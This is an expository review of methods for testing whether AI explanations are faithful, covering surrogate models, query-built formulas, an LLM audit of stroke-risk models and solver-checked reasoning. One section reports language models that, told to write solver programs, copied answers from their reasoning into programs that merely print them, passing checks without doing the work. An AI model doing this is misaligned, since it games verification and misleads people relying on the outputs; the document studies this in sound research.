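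Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far agreement on outputs carries over to agreement on reasons. Their surrogates are open language models, not trees or rules, and serve as stand-ins for closed models such as GPT-4o. For true-or-false questions about a passage, they computed each model's leaning,

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

and then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ, which is an attribution for that sentence. They compared the models by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relation.

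Across all pairs of 11 models, the median r² was 0.72 for the leanings and 0.45 for the attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the medians were 0.72 and 0.17. Across all their tests, the models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Two good models both lean towards "true" on one set of questions and "false" on the other, which produces a high correlation even if they agree on little else. Among questions with the answer "true", the figures were 0.50 for the leanings and 0.43 for the attributions. Among questions that both models answered correctly, they were about 0.2 for the leanings and more than 0.5 for the attributions. The study therefore shows that high overall agreement on answers is poor evidence of agreement on reasons, but not that models always agree more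 on answers than on reasons.

The same can happen with a symbolic surrogate. The lender's additive model makes the right decision in all 16 cases, but it gives the applicant 1 point each for late payments, debt and missing collateral. The Shapley values for the lender's own formula are 4, 1.5 and 1.5, respectively. An explainer that described the additive model would say the three reasons counted equally.

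An average also hides large differences between cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other cases. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify these cases. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the kind of claim in the explanation. For example, to test the claim that missing collateral was a reason for the refusal, one would change the collateral and run the target again, since a high score for matching decisions doesn't establish that claim.

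## Having the language model build the symbolic model from queries

An explainer that can query the target and run calculations can test claims like this itself, and it can also write the symbolic model. It chooses inputs to send to the target, analyses the outputs with code, and produces a formula or program along with its text. Anyone with query access can then run the formula or program and the target on new inputs and score how well their outputs match, without first having to interpret the text.

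In the lender example, 2L + 3HN and 2L + 1.5H + 1.5N give the loan applicant identical SHAP values, but one more query, with collateral added, is enough to distinguish them.

When the target returns a number, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

where f is the target, g is the explainer's formula and m is the target's average output. A score of 1 means that the two always match, and 0 means that the formula does no better than giving the average every time.

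### Choosing queries and running code

Letting a language model choose its own queries helps it, and better data is only part of the reason. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had GPT-4o work out small programs, artificial languages and equations from economics. With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method that weighs the possible rules kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it chose further inputs itself. When it was given those same inputs and outputs as a finished list, it did worse than when it had chosen them, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses. In 17 of the 20 failures the researchers examined on the small programs, GPT-4o had proposed a needlessly complicated rule.

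For the programs and languages, another language model graded GPT-4o's descriptions from 0 to 10. Running code is a stricter test than grading descriptions. In *Trace2ST* (2026), a language model writes programs for industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 programs, 40 reproduced the recording exactly at the first check, and 43 did so within three checks. On new recordings, average agreement with the original controllers was 94%. In an earlier trial, one program reached only 70% because the recording gave only a minimum duration for a timer. The language model assumed 1 second, but the true setting was 1.5 seconds. An explainer with query access could have found the setting by holding the input for longer.

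A language model's ability to calculate seems to matter more than its access to the target's internals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a known relationship in some of them. They gave GPT-6 Astra the networks' weights in the prompt and no tools. It recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but on networks with 3,457 weights it recovered an interaction between two laboratory values in only one run out of three. When it could run code, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and it did just as well when it could see only the networks' predictions.

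### A blinded audit of stroke models

Simulated data contain only the patterns that researchers put there. A second preprint from November 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used data from real patients, but still only one dataset and one explainer. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s and recorded 25 facts about each patient at the start.

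Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients: logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. Each kind predicted two outcomes, death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. That made eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function δ to its output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The outputs are log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a 50% risk to 27%.

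| Planted flaw | Effect on the log-odds | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Falls by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | The factor's effect becomes its negative | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Rises or falls by 1 above a cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it couldn't see the models or any real patient. It had to give an explanation in words, followed by a formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a format that a program could check. The prompt did not mention planted flaws. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

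Before the first run, Liu and Yang settled the judging rules and amended the study in seven places, once because the tool's error messages had exposed the code that added the flaws. After the runs, a program searched the record of every tool call and found no attempt to look inside a model in the runs that had only query access.

On the inputs of later patients, GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's formula, and scored higher on 28 of the 32 models. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-6 Astra could use any number of terms. The analyst's formula had 42 terms, only two of them interactions, which Liu and Yang chose in advance, so it could not represent the planted groups exactly. Both did worst on the neural networks, where GPT-6 Astra's formulas were off by 0.27 on average, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 57%.

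GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the same flaw, the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 95% interval for the detection rate, 80% to 99%, is based on 24 cases.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's prompt named the same three kinds, but the script was also given a list of risk factors whose direction is well established, while GPT-6 Astra had to supply these from its own knowledge. An explainer would be most useful for flaws that nobody thought to write a script for, and the study doesn't test any of those.

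### Why most reported problems failed the check

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, most of which nobody had planted. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models, and 60% failed the check, where they had expected at most 10%.

The check looked at a model's average behaviour and, for steps and groups, required an effect of at least 0.25. Many reports described something smaller, or something that happened only for one sort of patient. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang therefore sorted the failures into three classes:

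| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Misjudged group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

On this interpretation, only 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Most of the other failures were reports of small steps, and tree-based models consist of steps, so a thorough reader will always find many of them. The interpretation is reasonable, but its thresholds were chosen after the results were known. The prompt also defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected. A tiny step doesn't meet that definition, so an accurate report of one can still be a false alarm.

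The claims about direction were much less reliable. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals. Apart from those, when GPT-6 Astra claimed that a model reversed the effect of an established risk factor, the claim was almost never true of the model's average behaviour.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first in the list. That would help a hospital that knew its model had a flaw, but an auditor usually doesn't know. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem on the list was not in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every reported problem before a person reads it. The check needs only more queries, not data on what happened to patients.

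### Unexpected relationships and later patients

A model may have learned something true about strokes that doctors don't know. From the clean models, GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships that were not on the list of established factors. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who joined the trial after the training period. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the predicted direction after adjustment for all 25 inputs and its 95% interval excluded zero.

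For comparison, they ran a regression scan, which searches the training data directly for strong relationships. They also tested the strongest interactions in the models and random pairs of inputs. The last column covers only relationships that had first passed the same test on the training patients.

| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
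| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the scan's list was shorter and held only its strongest candidates. GPT-6 Astra and the scan are about equal there. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage, because the trial is public and researchers have analysed it many times.

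An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, so this is not a failure of fidelity. In their earlier study, Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships for each network in which none had been planted. These were real wiggles in the networks, and GPT-6 Astra gave their sizes correctly. But a doctor who reads "the model predicts a higher risk for these patients" may easily take it to mean that the risk really is higher.

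### The price of a readable formula

GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs. The longest had 347 terms. A computer can run such an explicit formula, but no doctor could read it and say what the model does. Liu and Yang describe it as something to test, and expect a shorter formula to be less faithful.

For the lender, the trade-off looks like this. The first two rows are the best formulas of their kind for the 16 possible applicants.

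| Formula | R² | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2L + 0.75 | 0.75 | 14 of 16 |
| 2L + 1.5H + 1.5N − 0.75 | 0.92 | 15 of 16 |
| 2L + 3HN | 1 | 16 of 16 |

The second formula has an R² of 0.92, but it subtracts 1.5 points from the score of every applicant who offers collateral. The lender's model subtracts 3 points if the applicant's debt is high and nothing if it is low, so the formula is wrong about the effect of collateral for every applicant.

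The stroke models show the same thing on a larger scale. The analyst's formula has the same form as the clean logistic regressions and should match them almost exactly. Its lowest R² on any logistic regression was 0.968, presumably for a copy with a planted flaw that it couldn't express. If so, leaving out a serious flaw lowered its R² by only about 0.03. The analyst's formula had a third of the terms and its R² was only 0.017 lower on average, but a small drop in R² doesn't mean the missing part is trivial.

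The exact formula for the lender is also shorter than the second one, because a product expresses the rule directly. So the length of a formula depends partly on the terms an explainer may use. In the audit, GPT-6 Astra could use weighted inputs, products of two inputs, and hinges, max(x − k, 0), which stay at 0 up to a cut-off k and then rise in a straight line. To write a step it needs two hinges. For example,

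max(age − 69, 0) − max(age − 70, 0)

is 0 up to age 69 and 1 from age 70. A model with dozens of small steps needs dozens of such pairs. One planted group consisted of patients with three particular findings at once, which products of two inputs can't capture exactly. Allowing conditions such as "if all three are present" would probably have shortened some formulas. It wouldn't remove the conflict, since every small effect that a shorter formula leaves out is real for some patients.

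### A correct formula beside an incorrect sentence

People who won't read 128 terms still need the model explained to them, and the score covers only the formula. Liu and Yang's programs scored the formulas, the problems and the relationships, but not the written explanations that came before them. An explainer could give the lender's formula as 2L + 3HN, match all 16 decisions, and still accompany it with the sentence about late payments and high debt, which omits collateral. Readers may trust that sentence more because it appears beside a perfect score.

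*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* ties the text more closely to the calculation. The explainer breaks an estimate down into a baseline, the contributions of named features and a remainder. An audit checks that these parts add up to the estimate, that the text states the value and signed contribution of every feature it cites, and that every number in the text comes from the breakdown. Further checks test whether the cited features are the influential ones and whether the recommended action is right.

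The arithmetic check would catch an invented number or a reversed sign, but not a missing interaction. The lender's narrated attributions would pass because they add up correctly (0 + 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7), even though they mislead the applicant about pledging a car. The check would also miss a false reason that a language model might add without a number.

### Formulas fitted to language models

If a language model makes the decisions, researchers can fit a formula to its answers in the same way. For *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients, described each in a prompt, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how well the patient's kidneys filter blood. They then fitted a formula to these estimates using age, sex, race and creatinine (a waste product in the blood). In this formula,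 race multiplies the estimate by a constant.

For otherwise identical patients, GPT-4's estimates of kidney function were 15.3% higher if the patient was Black, Claude's were 22.7% higher, and Gemini's were only 0.8% higher. Doctors once used an equation that raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since dropped as unfounded. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. The regression measures each model's adjustment for race, which a single answer would not reveal and the model might not mention in an explanation.

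Han and colleagues chose the variables and the form of the formula themselves, so the method can find only what they thought to include. They acknowledge that finding no bias doesn't prove there is none. Their main evidence for another formula, which predicts heart attacks and strokes, is that it did slightly better than standard risk scores on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank. This shows that the formula is useful, but not that it matches the language model. The kidney formulas also describe the language models inaccurately, because they gave smooth estimates while the models' estimates clustered around particular values. Han and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for a doctor who wants a good estimate.

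Researchers can also use a fitted formula to check what a language model reports about itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to imitate the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat to buy. Each character's weights for five attributes were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. The researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind each model's new choices, and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

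The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The correlations also rose for choices that the models had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. So language models can have some knowledge of how they weigh things, and training can increase it. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models produce their reports by introspection.

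Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, build the formula from the reasons that the language model gives. The model classifies a text, such as a film review, and reports a probability along with five factors and a weight for each. The researchers change the weights slightly, show the model the same text with the same factors and the new weights, and ask for a new probability. After many repeats they fit

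p = β₁w₁ + … + β₅w₅

where p is the probability, w₁ to w₅ are the weights, and each β shows how strongly the reported probability responds to one factor.

Across four language models and three tasks, R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, about the same as for LIME. The formulas left most of the variation unexplained, though some of it is probably random, because language models don't always repeat their answers. In a further test, a language model rewrote the texts to reflect different weights, and the formulas predicted the new probabilities better than a constant did. In the final published version, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) worded their main claim more cautiously, saying that users can assess whether a model "appears to behave consistently" with its explanations.

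This method can show only consistency. It varies the weights the model claims to use, so a reason the model leaves out cannot appear in the formula. If the lender's language model refused a loan because of a manager's note but listed only late payments and debt as its reasons, the fitted formula would have no term for the note.

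## Checking the text against a formal model

When an explainer writes a sentence and a formula separately, the sentence can be wrong even if the formula is right. A stricter method checks the text itself. A translator turns the explainer's text into something a computer can run, and a program rejects the text if the result disagrees with the target.

The lender's model is small enough to check completely. A translator turns the sentence about late payments and high debt into the rule "refuse anyone with at least one late payment and high debt". A program runs this rule and the model (2L + 3HN, with a refusal at 5 or more) on all 16 possible applicants and finds the four mismatches already described. The rule wrongly refuses two applicants with collateral and wrongly accepts two with three late payments.

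The explainer can use these mismatches to revise the text. Adding "and no collateral" fixes both wrong refusals, but the rule now wrongly accepts a third applicant with three late payments, so three mismatches remain. The next version, "refuse at three late payments, or at one or more with high debt and no collateral", matches the model in all 16 cases.

The result depends on the translation, though. A translator could take "with high debt and no collateral" to apply to the three late payments as well. That reading has three mismatches, so the program would reject a correct text. A translator might also use background knowledge of lending to add an exception for collateral to the original sentence, and the program would then treat the text as if it contained that exception.

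### From a text back to a formula

*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) automates this loop for symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The formula is explicit but hard for many people to read, and language models tend to round its numbers or leave out interactions when they describe it.

An explainer gets the formula and describes it in words. A second language model, the validator, reads the description and writes down the formula it implies. A program then computes the largest difference between the two,

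δ = max |g(x) − f(x)|

where f is the original formula, g is the rebuilt one, and x runs over 200 inputs spread evenly at random. The text passes if δ is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome. If it fails, the explainer writes a more detailed text, up to the last of five levels:

| Level | What the text should cover | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 4.8% |
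| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 63.3% |
| 2 | How large the effects are relative to each other | 15.7% |
| 3 | Curves and interactions | 11.0% |
| 4 | A full mathematical account of every term | 5.2% |

The test allows only small errors. For the lender's scores, 2% of the standard deviation is about 0.05 points. The formula 2L + 1.5H + 1.5N − 0.75 has an R² of 0.92 but is wrong by 0.75 points for every applicant, so it would fail by a wide margin. The test can miss rare errors, however. If a text misdescribes the formula for 1% of inputs, a sample of 200 random inputs will miss the error about 13% of the time.

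Mayrhuber and colleagues ran the loop five times on each of ten formulas for each of five datasets, for a total of 250 runs. A text passed in 84% of the runs. The pass rate was lowest (62%) on a standard test problem with curves and interactions, and 100% on another where the search always found the same short formula, x₁x₂.

A text can pass even if the formula describes the data badly. On one dataset of waves and interactions, the formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30, yet 90% of runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable because users learn what the model computes, even if the model is poor. That is right if the formula is the model people use. But if someone had fitted the formula to imitate a black box and reached an R² of only 0.12, a text could pass the test and be almost useless as an account of the black box. The true function behind x₁x₂ also had two other variables,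 which a faithful description of the formula would not mention.

They also examined why some runs needed more detail than others. In four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different formulas, and they conclude that translating the text back is the main bottleneck. The evidence for this is weak. In two of those four datasets, the search found the same formula every time, so differences between formulas could not add to the variation. Each repeated run also used a new explanation as well as a new translation, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

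### How a vague text could pass

Most texts passed at level 1, where the explainer only has to name each term and give the direction of its effect. That is enough for x₁x₂, whose only term is the whole formula. The formulas fitted to a diabetes dataset also had a median passing level of 1, but they are weighted sums, and names and directions can't determine a weight to within 2%. Either their texts contained numbers that level 1 doesn't require, or the validator got the numbers in some other way.

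Copying is the most likely answer, because the explainer has the formula in its prompt and can repeat the weights. The text would then be accurate, but the level would be weak evidence of how simple the text was. Mayrhuber and colleagues don't report how many of the passing texts contained the formula's numbers.

The validator may also be guessing with help from feedback. After a failed attempt, it rereads the text along with its wrong formula and the size of its error. This retry helped most where the validator tended to get the structure right and the numbers slightly wrong. Suppose a text about the lender states only that late payments and high debt without collateral each raise the score. The validator guesses L + HN and is told that its largest error is 5 points. Only two formulas with positive whole-number weights fit that error, 2L + 3HN and L + 6HN. The validator could then have an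 even chance of passing, although the text contains no numbers.

Both roles also use the same language model, Llama 3 8B, with different instructions and settings. If the explainer writes "high debt and missing collateral add 3 points", this could mean 3 points together or 3 points each. A copy of the same model may choose the intended meaning where an applicant would choose the other. *SymStep* (2026) makes a related objection to an older system in which a language model checked its own reasoning, because errors can go undetected when the same model makes and verifies a claim. In the formula loop, a program makes the final comparison, so a formula that is wrong on the sampled inputs can't pass, but a text that people would misread can still pass if Llama 3 interprets it as intended.

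Researchers could measure how much of the pass rate is guesswork by giving the validator an empty text, or one about a different formula, and counting how often it still passed. They could also use a different language model as the validator and leave out the hint about the error. As a similar safeguard, *TRUE* (2026), a framework for explaining how language models reason, requires its executor to work out the answer from the explanation without seeing the problem, and the explanation may not state the answer or any intermediate values. However, an explanation passes only if the executor reaches the correct answer, even if the model gave a different one. An accurate account of a model's mistake would therefore fail, and a sound method that the model never used would pass.

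### Auditing a narration in layers

Text that contains numbers is easier to check, because a program can compare the numbers with a record. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* applies such checks to advice about school courses. A statistical model estimated how much advanced maths courses would raise each student's chance of going to a four-year college. A program broke each estimate down, and a large language model described the breakdown. The researchers trained a small language model with about 2 billion active parameters to produce the estimate, breakdown, description and advice by itself.

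This is the breakdown for one student:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| High maths score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average family status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to finish a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Maths score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Residual | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

The audit has four layers. The first checks that the parts add up to the estimate and that the text gives the value and contribution of every feature it cites. The second checks that the cited features are the influential ones. The third checks that the advice matches the right decision, or the upstream model's decision where nobody knows the right one. The fourth checks for the worst mistake, recommending the course to students it would harm.

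The researchers chose this breakdown over SHAP partly because it can leave a residual, whereas SHAP values always add up exactly. The two lenders described earlier, with the formulas 2L + 3HN and 2L + 1.5H + 1.5N, had identical SHAP tables for the applicant with a score of 7. Suppose a program instead measures each feature's separate effect against the average over all 16 applicants. For the first lender, the average score is 3.75, late payments add 1, and debt and missing collateral add 0.75 each, which leaves a residual of 0.75. For the second lender, the average is 4.5, the contributions are the same, and the residual is zero. The residual shows that the first list of reasons is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing.

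A declared residual helps readers only if they see it. The printed description of the student's case gives every number in the table except the residual. A reader who adds up the numbers in the prose gets 0.1949 instead of 0.2150. The missing 0.0201 is larger than the combined effect of maths and school climate, which has its own sentence in the description.

The language model could add interpretation only from a short list of phrases generated from the upstream model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". This restriction is a practical way to address the unsupported assumptions in narrated SHAP values, because a language model that may only repeat the pattern can't invent a reason why maths scores matter.

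On 1,834 students the small model had not seen, 98.8% of its narrations passed the checks on numbers and wording. Most of the rest had minor slips, such as the wrong direction word for a small contribution. But these checks compare the prose with the small model's own breakdown, so a narration can pass them and still misdescribe the upstream model. The small model's estimates correlated with the upstream model's at only 0.71, and the two models agreed on the most important feature for 81% of students.

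Before studying real students, the researchers ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. They trained the small model either on the exact effects or on estimates from a realistic statistical model. The treatment benefited 97% of students in one version and about 73% in the other.

| Share who benefit, source of the estimates | Narrations that passed | Citations of irrelevant features | Harmed students advised to take the treatment |
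|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, exact effects | 99.8% | 0% | 29% |
| 97%, statistical model | 99.8% | 26% | 100% |
| 73%, exact effects | 99.8% | 0% | 3% |
| 73%, statistical model | 99.8% | 26% | 37% |

The pass rate was the same in every row. With the realistic estimates, about a quarter of the cited features did not influence the true effect, and in the 97% version every harmed student got a fluent recommendation to go ahead. The statistical model had already made that mistake for 93% of the harmed students, so the small model mostly repeated it. The small model also made its own mistakes, as the 29% in the first row shows.

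The same thing happened with the real students. The upstream model advised 34 of the 1,834 against the course, while the small model recommended it to all of them. Their decisions agreed 98.1% of the time, the same rate that a program that always said yes would achieve. The layer that compares decisions is useful only if someone also compares the agreement rate with that baseline.

### Reasoning that a program runs

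For self-explanations, developers can avoid translating a finished text by having the language model write its reasoning as a program from the start. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a chain of symbolic steps, which a deterministic solver (one that always gives the same output for the same input) then used to compute the answer. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the steps can be in Python, PDDL (a language for planning problems) or Datalog (a language for facts and rules). *Logic-LM* (2023) did the same for logic problems and added a last stage that translates the solver's result back into ordinary language.

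The answer in these designs must depend on the written steps, unlike in an ordinary chain-of-thought, because the solver has no other input. But *Logic-LM* claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and the language model that writes the formulation is still a black box. The University of Pennsylvania's project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists making the translation stage more interpretable as an open challenge.

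The benefit comes from running the program, not from writing in code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 40 kinds of problem. Running the code beat reasoning in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When the language model wrote code and then worked out the result without running it, the advantage was 0.15 points.

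Even when a language model writes a program that runs, the program may not do the reasoning. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 outputs from three language models on scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The prompt told the models to write a program to solve each problem and not to solve it themselves, but in 85% of cases they started solving it in their reasoning text.

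Most of the programs then computed the answer again, so the effort was merely wasted. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 copied at least part of the answer from the reasoning text, and 47 of these just printed it. When the answer in the text was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search. When the answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed. Someone who looks only at outputs can't tell these 26 from programs that solve the problem.

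Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, which the program received only when it ran, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. The lender could likewise have the language model write its program before seeing the applicant's details, so that it has to write a rule and can't just write "print refused".

### Having a solver check each step

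Researchers can also let the language model reason in ordinary language and check the steps with a solver. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step into logic, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the step contradicts what came before or follows from it. If it does neither, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if no premise supports it, or if the language model can't translate it.

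In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, and a document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. To support the step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", the system adds the premise

age(x, y) ≤ y − birth year(x)

which says that people are at most as old as the difference between the years. The step follows, and so does the conclusion that Charlie qualifies.

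The example also contains a translation error. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. People know that this sentence is false because Charlie must be 17 or 18. But the formal premise includes only the upper limit from the common-sense fact and omits the lower limit, which makes the sentence false. An age of 14 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15", so a solver with these formulas would find that the step doesn't follow, but it would not find a contradiction.

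| Questions | Correct answers overall | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Passing the check is a good sign, especially for logic puzzles, but most reasoning fails, including much that led to a correct answer. Showing the language model the errors and having it rewrite its reasoning mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. For logic puzzles, the pass rate rose to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, to 74.1%. For tax law, both rose, to 25.2% and 81.4%.

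Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the language model writes the next one, so that an early error can't spread. Each step gets the score

λ × R(premises) + (1 − λ) × R(proof)

where λ sets the balance. R(premises) is 1 if the premises come from the problem or acceptable common sense and don't contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. R(proof) is 1 if the solver proves the step, 0 if it refutes it, and something in between if it can't decide. If the score is too low, the language model goes back and tries again.

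This reduced the share of unverified steps for most of the seven language models and eight sets of questions. For Gemini 2.5 on one set of logic problems, it fell from 76% to 28%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 79% to 78%. For GPT-4o mini on questions from LogiQA, unverified steps fell from 46% to 16% and correct answers from 62% to 55%. Accuracy rose in many other cases, but more verified steps don't guarantee better answers.

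A reasoning step can be valid but useless. "The applicant has two late payments, so they have at least one" is true, but it doesn't help decide the case. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore uses a solver to separate steps that make progress from those that only repeat what is known. A proof can also be empty because its premises contradict each other. If a translation accidentally states that the applicant both has and lacks collateral, every conclusion follows, including "refuse" and "grant". *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains language models to write formal versions of problems, and rejects malformed and vacuous versions for this reason. It also states that access to a solver doesn't by itself make reasoning reliable.

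### A valid argument can be false of the model

Suppose an explainer justifies the lender's refusal like this: "The lender refuses anyone with at least one late payment and high debt. This applicant has two late payments and high debt. Therefore the lender refuses." A solver would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the conclusion matches the lender's decision. But the lender has no such rule, and the applicant still doesn't learn about collateral.

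People who trust a checked explanation may be relying on each step being valid, on the answer following from the steps, or on the text describing the model that made the decision. A solver can prove the first two, but only for the formal version of the explanation. Feng and colleagues say their system can prove that the formal steps follow from the premises, but not that the original text or the premises are correct. Logic alone cannot show whether the text describes the lender's model, because that depends on how the model behaves. Testing this requires running the model, as in the check of all 16 applicants.

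The exception is a system in which the formal version makes the decision. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), which uses programs to solve visual puzzles, points out that a language model can output a rule such as "spirals versus non-spirals" but rely on something else to sort the pictures. If a program containing the rule sorts them, the rule governs the result, though a translation of that program into prose could still be wrong.

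In some settings, it is useful to check an explanation without examining the model. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's rules and the agency's explanation into logic, and a solver tests whether the explanation, the facts and the decision are consistent with the law. In one case, the agency ended a person's benefits because their income was too high. The explanation passed because the person's income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and identified the regulation involved.

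The solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time on 50 cases, each tested with its original decision and with the decision reversed. Reversing the decision creates an obvious contradiction, so this result doesn't show how well the system would catch subtler faults in real letters. The system was less reliable at identifying the right regulation. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed regulations and false alarms and are at best 1, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

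Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla intend the system to judge whether a justification is lawful, whatever produced the decision. An applicant who wants to appeal needs to know whether the justification is lawful. But the same letter about income would have passed even if the agency's software had ended the benefits because of a wrong address.
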